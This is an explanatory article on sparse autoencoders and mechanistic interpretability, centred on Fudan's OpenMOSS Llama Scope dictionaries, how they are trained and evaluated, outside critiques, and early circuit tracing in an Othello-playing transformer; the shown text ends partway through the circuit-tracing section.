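# Sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability in Chinese labs since 2024

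## What are sparse autoencoders and circuits, and where did the field stand in early 2024?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by analyzing its internal activity and weights. One of its central tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activity of a large one as a short list of components that people may be able to interpret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much of the early work on language models. From 2024 on, universities and companies in mainland China adopted the method, most visibly the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai and Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. Their work builds on ideas that others published between 2022 and mid-2024.

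### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). In Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model that the Fudan team later analyzed, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model), each with an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention moves information between tokens. When the model reaches the word "it", an attention layer can fetch what earlier tokens recorded about the thing "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token by itself. Neither part replaces the token's vector; each adds to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps in a form that simplifies to

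x_mid = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The word "activation" means the vector that the model computes for one token at one point, whether that point is the residual stream after layer 15 or the output of a single MLP.

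An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the layer's output. Going through the neurons one at a time and writing down what each responds to seemed hopeless for years, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Another, in the older image classifier Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

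### The superposition hypothesis

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a neural network stores each feature (roughly, a property of the input, such as "this is Korean") as a direction, and that it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. Each neuron is one axis of the space, so if the features don't line up with the axes, one neuron responds a little to many features.

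The directions need to overlap only slightly. In *Llama Scope*, the Fudan team's first big SAE release, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) placed 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The most similar pair had a cosine of 0.09, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it looks slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. If features are rare, few of them are active at once, so the interference stays small and a nonlinear step can filter most of it out. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing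 in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from toy models to large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron.

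In late 2026 the objections became much broader. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the cat-and-car network, and that architectural flaws and weak tools had made its late layers look incoherent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. Against this, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, which leaves many more neurons to interpret. The dispute is still open, but it had hardly begun in 2024, when the Fudan team used superposition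 as its working framework while citing some counterexamples.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store features as overlapping directions, someone who wants to read them has to find the directions first. An SAE learns them from data. It takes an activation x with d numbers and describes it with n features, where n is many times larger than d:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. The encoder E is a matrix with one row per feature, and each row scores how far x points towards that feature. The result f is a list of n feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder D has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions, each times its strength, plus a constant c. Training runs over billions of activations and adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity small:

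loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features and so pushes most of them to zero; λ sets the penalty's weight. No one specifies the features in advance. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a meaning for it.

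The L1 penalty has an awkward side effect. Suppose the true strength of a feature is 2 and nothing else is active. Minimising (2 − f)² + λf gives f = 2 − λ/2, so the SAE reports the strength as lower than it is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, working at OpenAI, dropped the penalty and used a rule from 2013 that had not been part of the standard recipe for language models:

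f = TopK(E (x − c))

TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets all others to zero. The loss is then ‖x − x̂‖², and the researcher sets the sparsity by choosing K instead of tuning λ. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and the gap grew with scale. Fudan started from TopK and modified it. DeepMind preferred a third option, JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own learned threshold, so the number of active features can differ from token to token.

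Evaluations of SAEs usually report L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of features active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, but groups define it differently. Fudan's He and colleagues compute it as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖². DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports the unexplained share instead, and measures the error relative to that of always guessing the average activation. Percentages from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable, since a reconstruction that always guessed the average would explain zero percent by DeepMind's measure and more than zero by Fudan's, unless the average was zero.

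Delta LM loss is the more informative measure. Researchers run the language model, replace the real activation at one point with the SAE's reconstruction, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. How good the result looks depends on the baseline. OpenAI's largest SAE kept 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance when compared with blanking the activation out entirely. But Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

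### A worked example in the plane

Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions but the model uses three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. If the decoder holds the three directions, the encoder is the transposed decoder, and the constants are left out, each feature's score is the dot product of x with that feature's direction.

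Suppose the feature at 120 degrees is active with strength 2 and the others are off. The activation is x = (−1, √3), and the three scores are −1, 2 and −1. The negative scores are interference, which ReLU removes, leaving 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then reconstructs exactly (−1, √3).

Now suppose two features are active, with strength 2 at 0 degrees and strength 1 at 120 degrees. The activation is x = (1.5, √3/2), and the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. After ReLU, only the first feature is nonzero, at 1.5 instead of 2. TopK with K = 2 would not recover the second, because its score is already zero. By Fudan's formula, the explained variance is 1 − 0.75/3, or 75 percent, even though one of the two active features is missing.

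The two strengths can still be recovered from x. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors to stand for red, green and blue, and notes that x determines the strengths uniquely as long as at most two of them are above zero. Solving for them here gives 2 and 1 again. But no ReLU encoder can do this for every pair, whatever its weights. To read the first feature correctly alongside either of the others, its row would have to score 1 on the first direction and 0 on the other two. That is impossible because the three directions add up to zero, so their scores must too. When all three features are active, no method can recover the strengths, because raising them all by the same amount leaves x unchanged.

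Feature directions can overlap much less in real models than in the plane. By a standard bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, the worst overlap among n = 32,768 directions in d = 4,096 dimensions can be as low as about 0.015, compared with 0.5 for the three directions in the plane. They prove that if features are either on or off and their directions are well spread out, a score-and-threshold decoder identifies the active features with high probability when up to roughly d/log n of them are on at random. If the decoder must work for every possible combination of active features, the limit drops to the order of √d. Sparsity makes this scheme possible, but an SAE can miss features even when the model has kept them.

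### Transcoders, circuits and steering

An SAE describes which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing that computation, because a single feature can depend on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by using an SAE-like network with sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Leaving attention aside, the influence of an early transcoder feature on a later one at the same token is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

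Dunefsky and colleagues use the same idea to interpret features without looking at any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the vocabulary items with the strongest direct connection were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it presumably fires on certain European surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind comparison, they also judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. The difference is too small to favour either method, but the result suggests that transcoders lose little interpretability.

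A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a behaviour, such as recognising that the second year in "from 1732 to 17…" must be later than the first. To trace one, a researcher starts from a feature, finds the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeats this for each of those, discarding weak links. OpenMOSS later extended this method to attention, using a sparse substitute called Lorsa, and to whole replacement models. It also used crosscoders to compare layers and models.

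Steering means changing a model's output by adding or suppressing a feature direction while the model runs. It is also a way to check a feature's label. A feature that is active on passages about a bridge might only correlate with the topic. If increasing it makes the model talk about the bridge, that is much better evidence for the label than the activation alone.

### Where things stood

At the beginning of 2024, the best-known SAE result came from a toy model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues had split those neurons into 4,096 features in the dictionary they studied most closely, and many of the features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people use.

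Between May and August 2024, three companies scaled up the method. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security holes in code, and deception. Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. But 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated over ten million tokens. OpenAI reduced that share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that makes dead features active again.

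| Work | Model | Where | Features per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer transformer | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | L1 penalty |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | L1 penalty |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | Residual stream, one late layer | Up to 16 million | TopK |
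| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, part of 27B) | Every layer of 2B and 9B: attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |

Claude and GPT-4 are closed models, so outsiders could not build much on those dictionaries. With Gemma Scope, by contrast, DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for models that anyone can download. But training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted substantially from full decomposition towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

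Researchers in China had approached the same questions by studying neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021; conference version 2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft Research looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early Google language model. For a fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", they raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its actual value and added up how much the probability of the right answer responded. They then kept the neurons that scored high across many phrasings of the fact, an average of 4.13 per fact. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only because they were highly active made almost no difference. These effects matter more than the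 small number of neurons, which is partly a result of the team adjusting its cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

The other study, *Language-Specific Neurons* by Tang, Luo and colleagues, came out of Renmin University and Microsoft Research Asia in February 2024. The researchers fed open models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages and recorded how often every neuron fired for each language. They then calculated the entropy of each neuron's firing rates, which is near zero if it fires for a single language and high if it fires equally often for all of them. They selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, these were about 23,000 neurons, mostly in the first few and last few layers. Only 836 were specific to English, which dominates the model's training data. When the researchers switched off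 the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a Chinese question in a mix of Traditional characters and English.

The separation between languages looked clean when they measured how well the model predicted text in each one, but much less clean when the model generated text. Without its French neurons, the model's scores on a ten-point scale, graded by GPT-4, fell from 4.19 to 2.50 in French, but also from 3.51 to 2.29 in Spanish. Related languages may rely on some of the same computations, or each neuron may have several functions, and it is hard to distinguish these explanations by studying neurons alone. He and colleagues suggested applying the insights of both neuron studies to SAE features. For that they needed a dictionary for every layer of a widely used open model.

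## How did Fudan's OpenMOSS team build Llama Scope, and how good is it?

OpenMOSS released Llama Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders, in October 2024. Researchers at Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory built it for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the version of Meta's model trained to continue text but not to act as a chat assistant.

Llama Scope has four kinds of dictionary for each of the 32 layers: SAEs for the residual stream after the layer, the attention output, and the MLP output, and transcoders for the MLP. Each kind comes in two sizes, with 32,768 and 131,072 features, which makes 256 dictionaries and about 21 million features in total. The team counts all 256 as SAEs, although 64 are transcoders. Many of the features probably duplicate one another, as Lieberum and colleagues suspect of the more than 30 million in Gemma Scope.

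He and colleagues released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and published their training and visualization code. The features are also on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can type in a sentence and see which of the residual-stream features respond to it.

### How the training works

The training text came from SlimPajama, a large public collection of mostly web text. The team cut each document to 1,024 tokens and ran it through Llama, generating the activations during training instead of storing them on disk. It then normalized the activations, which are much longer vectors at some points in the model than at others, so that the same training settings would work at every point.

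The dictionaries learn with a modified TopK rule. Standard TopK ranks features by their encoder scores alone, which is reasonable as long as every decoder column has length 1. OpenMOSS put the length of the column into the ranking:

a = E x + b

s_i = a_i ‖D_i‖

f_i = a_i if s_i is among the K largest, otherwise 0

Here a_i is the score of feature i, D_i is its decoder column and ‖D_i‖ is the length of that column. The product s_i is the length of the vector the feature would add to the reconstruction. Suppose one feature has a score of 3 and a column of length 0.5, and another has a score of 2 and a column of length 1. With K = 1, standard TopK would keep the first, which adds a vector of length 1.5. The Fudan rule would keep the second, which adds a vector of length 2.

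The modified ranking also doesn't depend on the arbitrary split of a feature's scale between its encoder and decoder. Doubling a feature's encoder weights and halving its decoder column leaves its contribution unchanged, but under standard TopK the feature would rise in the ranking and might displace a more useful one.

Training starts with K = 4,096 and lowers it to 50 over the first 10 percent of the steps. In plain TopK training, each token updates only the features in its top K. At K = 50, that is one feature in 655 in the narrow dictionary and one in 2,621 in the wide one. At K = 4,096, it is one in 8 and one in 32. Starting with a high K gives many more features a chance to become useful before K falls, and so should leave fewer of them dead.

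After training, the team replaced TopK with a JumpReLU threshold θ:

f_i = a_i if s_i > θ, otherwise 0

TopK fixes the number of active features per token and also makes each feature depend on the scores of the others. A feature with the same score can be on in one passage and off in another because 50 other features scored higher. With a threshold, whether a feature is on depends only on the activation and that feature's own weights, which makes it much easier to trace what caused it. Unlike DeepMind, OpenMOSS sets its threshold only after training, so the encoder and decoder are not trained to work with it.

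### The team's own evaluation

Llama Scope's SAEs use about 50 active features per token, compared with about 150 for older L1 SAEs, and reconstruct the activations equally well or better. Someone reading the features by hand therefore has far fewer to examine for each token.

It is unclear how much of the saving comes from Fudan's own modifications, the new ranking rule and the falling K. Ordinary TopK already has an advantage over ReLU SAEs, so isolating the modifications' effect requires a comparison with ordinary TopK. Fudan's version came out ahead in that comparison, but the team suspects a bug in its replication of ordinary TopK. The modifications are sensible, but their benefit will remain unknown until someone repeats the comparison with a working baseline.

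The team also tested the dictionaries on texts longer than the 1,024-token training limit. Reconstruction error rose by 12 percent, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. An SAE can usually reduce its error by using more features, so the rise in both shows that the dictionaries fit longer texts less well. The loss of quality is modest, and the dictionaries remain usable on longer documents.

A harder test was to apply the base-model dictionaries to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model. Replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction raised prediction loss by 0.090 in the instruct model and 0.162 in the base model. This made the correct next token about 9 percent less likely in the instruct model and about 15 percent less likely in the base model (as geometric means). The smaller rise does not show that the dictionaries fit the chat model better, because the rise also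 depends on how predictable the text is and how much a model relies on the details that the reconstruction loses. The result does suggest that fine-tuning leaves most feature directions unchanged, which would save anyone studying the chat model from training new dictionaries. At the last layer, however, the base dictionaries failed on the instruct model, plausibly because that layer writes almost directly to the output, which chat training changes most.

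In a wider dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. The team also found a feature for Brexit in a wide dictionary that had no counterpart in the narrow one, and takes this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn new concepts too. One example can't show how common this is, but it fits the way SAEs learn. A small dictionary reduces its error most by using its entries for frequent concepts, and Brexit is rare in web text.

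To find out whether people could make sense of the features, the team had GPT-4o judge 768 of them. It found no clear meaning in about 10 percent, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. A bigger problem than sampling error is that GPT-4o saw only the passages that activated each feature most strongly. If a feature fired strongly on Brexit and weakly on every mention of London, on tax law and on the letter B, it would pass because its top passages would all be about Brexit. Weak activations are usually far more numerous than strong ones, so this kind of test misses most of what a feature does.

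### Does a good label mean a real feature?

By then, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had introduced two more careful scoring methods that have become standard. In both, one language model writes a label for a feature, and a second uses the label to make predictions. In "detection", the second model picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A label that is too broad or too narrow gets a lower score in both.

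Even these scores have a serious weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced each model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Such a model has learned nothing and can't predict text. They then trained TopK SAEs on the randomized models' residual streams, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama label 100 features per SAE, and computed fuzzing scores.

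In the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped. The scoring method could still produce low scores: they fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh noise each time a token appeared. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer transformer. Llama-3.1-8B is much closer in size to the largest Pythia, where this difference disappeared.

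The scores are probably similar because a random network still turns the word "Paris" into a similar vector each time it appears. An SAE can find that vector, and the label "the word Paris" then predicts the feature's activation almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomized ones. The features therefore differed, although the aggregate score did not show it, and Heap and colleagues note that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones.

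Nobody in this dispute tested Llama Scope's GPT-4o scores directly, but the finding suggests that a randomized Llama might have scored nearly as well. If 90 percent of features have a recognizable meaning, a researcher can usually name what activates a feature, but Llama may not use that feature for anything.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. The team worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and repeated the tests at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 131,072 features, the same width as Llama Scope's wide dictionaries. In one version they fixed the decoder at random directions and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. On a labelling test that, unlike Fudan's,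 included weak activations and passages without any activation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the soft-frozen SAE is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, after which it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles to it. The closest pair in Fudan's test with random directions reached only 0.09. The soft-frozen SAE therefore had plenty of room to learn, and its encoder was free to change as well. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse, explaining 58 and 60 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for full training. Only about 30 percent of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 on the labelling test.

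Korznikov and colleagues selected the single best feature for recognizing a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Even with the strictly frozen decoder, that feature was right 70 percent of the time, the same as in the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck, so finding one that tracks a concept is weak evidence that the dictionary as a whole is right.

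The same team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a direction in 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. TopK, the method Fudan chose, did best on this test. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 percent of them, while three rival designs, including JumpReLU, recovered almost none. With realistic frequencies, where some features are thousands of times rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the rivals 7 to 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, so that measure did not distinguish them. The features TopK missed were the rare ones, even though the dictionary had exactly enough entries for every feature. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues also did not test Fudan's falling K or its conversion to a threshold.

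Looking at what a feature does to the output may be a better test. Paulo and colleagues built a random SAE with 131,072 directions and K = 50, the same as Llama Scope's wide dictionaries. When they added its features to the activations one at a time, an interpreter could not make sense of the effects on the output, even in late layers. Korznikov and colleagues found that their soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one at editing facts (making the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language people speak there), which seems to contradict this result. But their test trains a mask that selects many features at once, and a large enough set of random directions can be combined into nearly any change, so the test is easier to pass by luck than one that intervenes on single features.

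Another option is to compare features with concepts that people have labelled by hand. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports doing this with CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Several existing scores failed to distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations, but the scores that matched features to the annotated concepts succeeded, as did one other measure. The study proposed the matching scores itself, so outside replication would be useful. Doing the same for Llama Scope would require choosing a set of concepts and labelling them by hand in a large body of text.

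### What outsiders found when they used it

Two American groups have tested Llama Scope on their own tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help to build probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. To build each SAE probe, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

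Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with other methods by imagining a practitioner who picks, for each task, whichever method does best on validation data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should improve the results on new data. It didn't on Gemma 2 9B with DeepMind's dictionaries. The researchers then repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope's wide dictionary for layer 16. SAE probes again brought no overall gain, whether the training data was plentiful, scarce, imbalanced or often mislabeled. The probes did better than expected on a few tasks, which had not happened on Gemma.

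The failure on both models suggests a problem with SAEs in general rather than with Fudan's training. Llama Scope may also have started at a disadvantage. On Gemma, probes worked better with dictionaries that had more active features per token (a higher L0), so the team used the highest L0 available at each width. Llama Scope offers only one level of sparsity per width, and the dictionary tested had an L0 of 55. More fundamentally, a probe on raw activations can also use the information that an SAE discards, so it should be hard to beat when labelled examples are available. SAEs are most likely to help when nobody knows in advance what to look for, which this experiment did not test.

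The other test concerns claims about features. Many studies look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked-out solutions with activations on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that this method tends to find words that accompany reasoning, such as "wait" or "let us consider", and that sparsity makes the problem worse.

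Their argument assumes, roughly, that reasoning leaves two marks in an activation. One is a cue that always lies in the same direction. The other is a great deal of variation, spread evenly over many other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The argument also assumes that the dictionary has one feature for each of these directions. TopK keeps the 50 largest components, and the cue needs only one of those places, so it easily survives. If the variation covers 400 directions, the 50 largest components hold about half of its energy (the sum of the squares). If it covers 4,000, they hold about a tenth. Ma and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind for both TopK and the L1 penalty. The proof assumes directions at right angles and a fixed dictionary, whereas a real SAE could devote features to common combinations of directions. The proof therefore makes the failure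 plausible but doesn't show that it occurs.

One of their experiments used Llama Scope's narrow dictionary for the residual stream at layer 16. They took two collections of reasoning text, one of mathematics problems and one of general questions, and picked the 100 features that best separated each collection from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into web passages that contained no reasoning. Of the 100 features from the mathematics collection, 83 responded, as did 67 of the 100 from the general collection.

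Those counts somewhat overstate the support for the thesis, because they include small effects and use each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Only 37 and 26 features showed a large effect. But Ma and colleagues also examined 37 of the features that had not responded. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write passages that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate a feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. Gemini classified all 37 features as tracking something other than reasoning, such as a formal style or phrases that announce a plan, with high confidence in 30 cases.

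Ma and colleagues counted a feature as a reasoning feature only if it survived up to ten rounds of attack by a strong model. Perhaps no single direction could pass that test, and they accept that reasoning may be spread over many features. For users of Llama Scope, the practical lesson is that higher activation on reasoning text does not justify the label "reasoning feature" until someone has also looked for counterexamples.

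In DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, only 46 and 43 percent of the selected features responded to inserted tokens, and the average effect was less than half as large as in Llama. Llama Scope's features may depend more on individual words, but the gap could just as well reflect a difference between Llama and Gemma, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. None of the 40 Gemma features that went through the second test passed it either.

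### Llama Scope R1

OpenMOSS soon built dictionaries, called Llama Scope R1, for a model that does reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates them to February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model that January alongside R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek made the smaller model by training Llama-3.1-8B on R1's output, so it has the same layers and dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B.

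OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* has three sets of dictionaries, each trained on 800 million tokens. One set used SlimPajama, and another used OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with worked-out reasoning. The third used equal amounts of both. The model is the same for all three, so comparing them would show what an SAE learns from reasoning text that it doesn't learn from web pages. DeepMind used far more text for Gemma Scope, with 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE.

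The files take up 103 gigabytes. At the precision the team used, a dictionary with 32,768 features needs about 1.07 gigabytes, so that is enough for 96 dictionaries, one for each layer and each mix. Neuronpedia's entry for the mixed-text dictionary at layer 23, *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, lists a JumpReLU rule and a context of 1,024 tokens, as in the original Llama Scope. That context is a more serious limit here because R1-style reasoning often runs to many thousands of tokens, and the original dictionaries were less accurate beyond their training length.

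The quality of these dictionaries is largely unknown. OpenMOSS's README is 31 bytes long and contains no evaluation. Anyone can inspect individual features on Neuronpedia, and some look sensible. GPT-4o-mini labeled a layer 15 feature from the set trained only on mathematics "numeric values related to geometric calculations and equations". Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a layer 21 feature from the mixed set a label about formulas and distance, and Neuronpedia shows no score for it. Both labels name a topic in the text rather than a step in an argument, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. However, two features out of more than three million are weak evidence, and the passages used for the dashboards are only 128 tokens long, too short to contain much of an argument.

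Ma and colleagues tested this DeepSeek model, but with another group's SAE. In that SAE, 77 and 59 percent of the selected features responded to inserted tokens, and none of the 40 they examined further passed. Their insertion test takes about an hour per dictionary. Running it on Fudan's three mixes would show whether training on reasoning text produces more than better detectors for mathematical vocabulary.

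## How has OpenMOSS traced circuits through whole models?

OpenMOSS began tracing how features produce one another in February 2024, eight months before it released Llama Scope. Over the next two years the team went from tracing a tiny network that plays a board game to tracing a language model in which every attention and MLP layer has a sparse substitute, and attention was the hardest part of that work.

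### Othello-GPT

At the time, most researchers used activation patching to find which components of a network caused its output. They overwrote one component's activation, for instance with zeros or its average over other inputs, reran the rest of the model, and measured how much the output changed. Testing thousands of features this way takes thousands of runs. The new activation may also put the model in a state that no real input produces. Other components sometimes compensate for the overwritten one, so even an important component can seem to have little effect.

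He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, aimed to trace the causes of a model's behavior from a single ordinary run. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own. The network receives only a list of square numbers, so it has to compute which discs lie where, and earlier studies had shown that such networks do. The moves determine the true board, so the team could check what a feature stood for.

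The method depends on where the dictionaries sit. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the team trained one dictionary on the starting vectors and one on the output of every attention and MLP layer. Leaving out constants, the stream at any point is then approximately

x ≈ f₁D₁ + f₂D₂ + …

where the sum runs over the active features of all earlier layers, f is a feature's strength and D is its direction. Dictionaries for the residual stream itself are less convenient. The stream before a layer and the stream after it would each have its own dictionary, and nobody could subtract one description from the other to see what the layer had added.

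An attention head decides how much each token should attend to the tokens before it, and then copies information from them. If token i gives token j the attention weight A_ij, the head adds

A_i1 W x₁ + A_i2 W x₂ + …

to token i, where W is a fixed matrix. For given weights this is linear in x. The team could therefore put the sum of features in place of each x and read off how much every feature at every earlier token contributes to an attention feature.

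The weights themselves come from scores, each of which compares two tokens:

score_ij = (Q x_i) · (K x_j) = Σ_p Σ_q f_p f_q (Q D_p) · (K D_q)

Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Feature p is active at the token that attends, and feature q at the token it attends to. Each term in the double sum corresponds to one pair of features, so the largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the head's attention to that token.

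For the nonlinear MLP layers, He and colleagues held each neuron's gate (how far it is open on a given input) constant. Suppose two features add 3 and −1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The neuron outputs 2, and the method assigns the features contributions of 3 and −1. But if they add 1 and −2, the neuron is off, and both features get zero credit even though the second one turned it off. If the neuron would have suppressed a later feature, the second feature helped that later feature by turning the neuron off, but the method does not count this effect. The team acknowledged this limitation. For 180 MLP features, it also compared the five most important contributors found by this method with the five found by a form of patching. The average overlap (shared contributors divided by all contributors on either list) was 0.68, or about four of the five.

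One of the circuits detects when a disc has changed colour. Three features in the first attention layer represent three moves along one line of the board and the colours of the discs. A feature in the second layer's MLP combines them like an AND gate, firing only when the middle disc belongs to the opponent and the outer two to the player.

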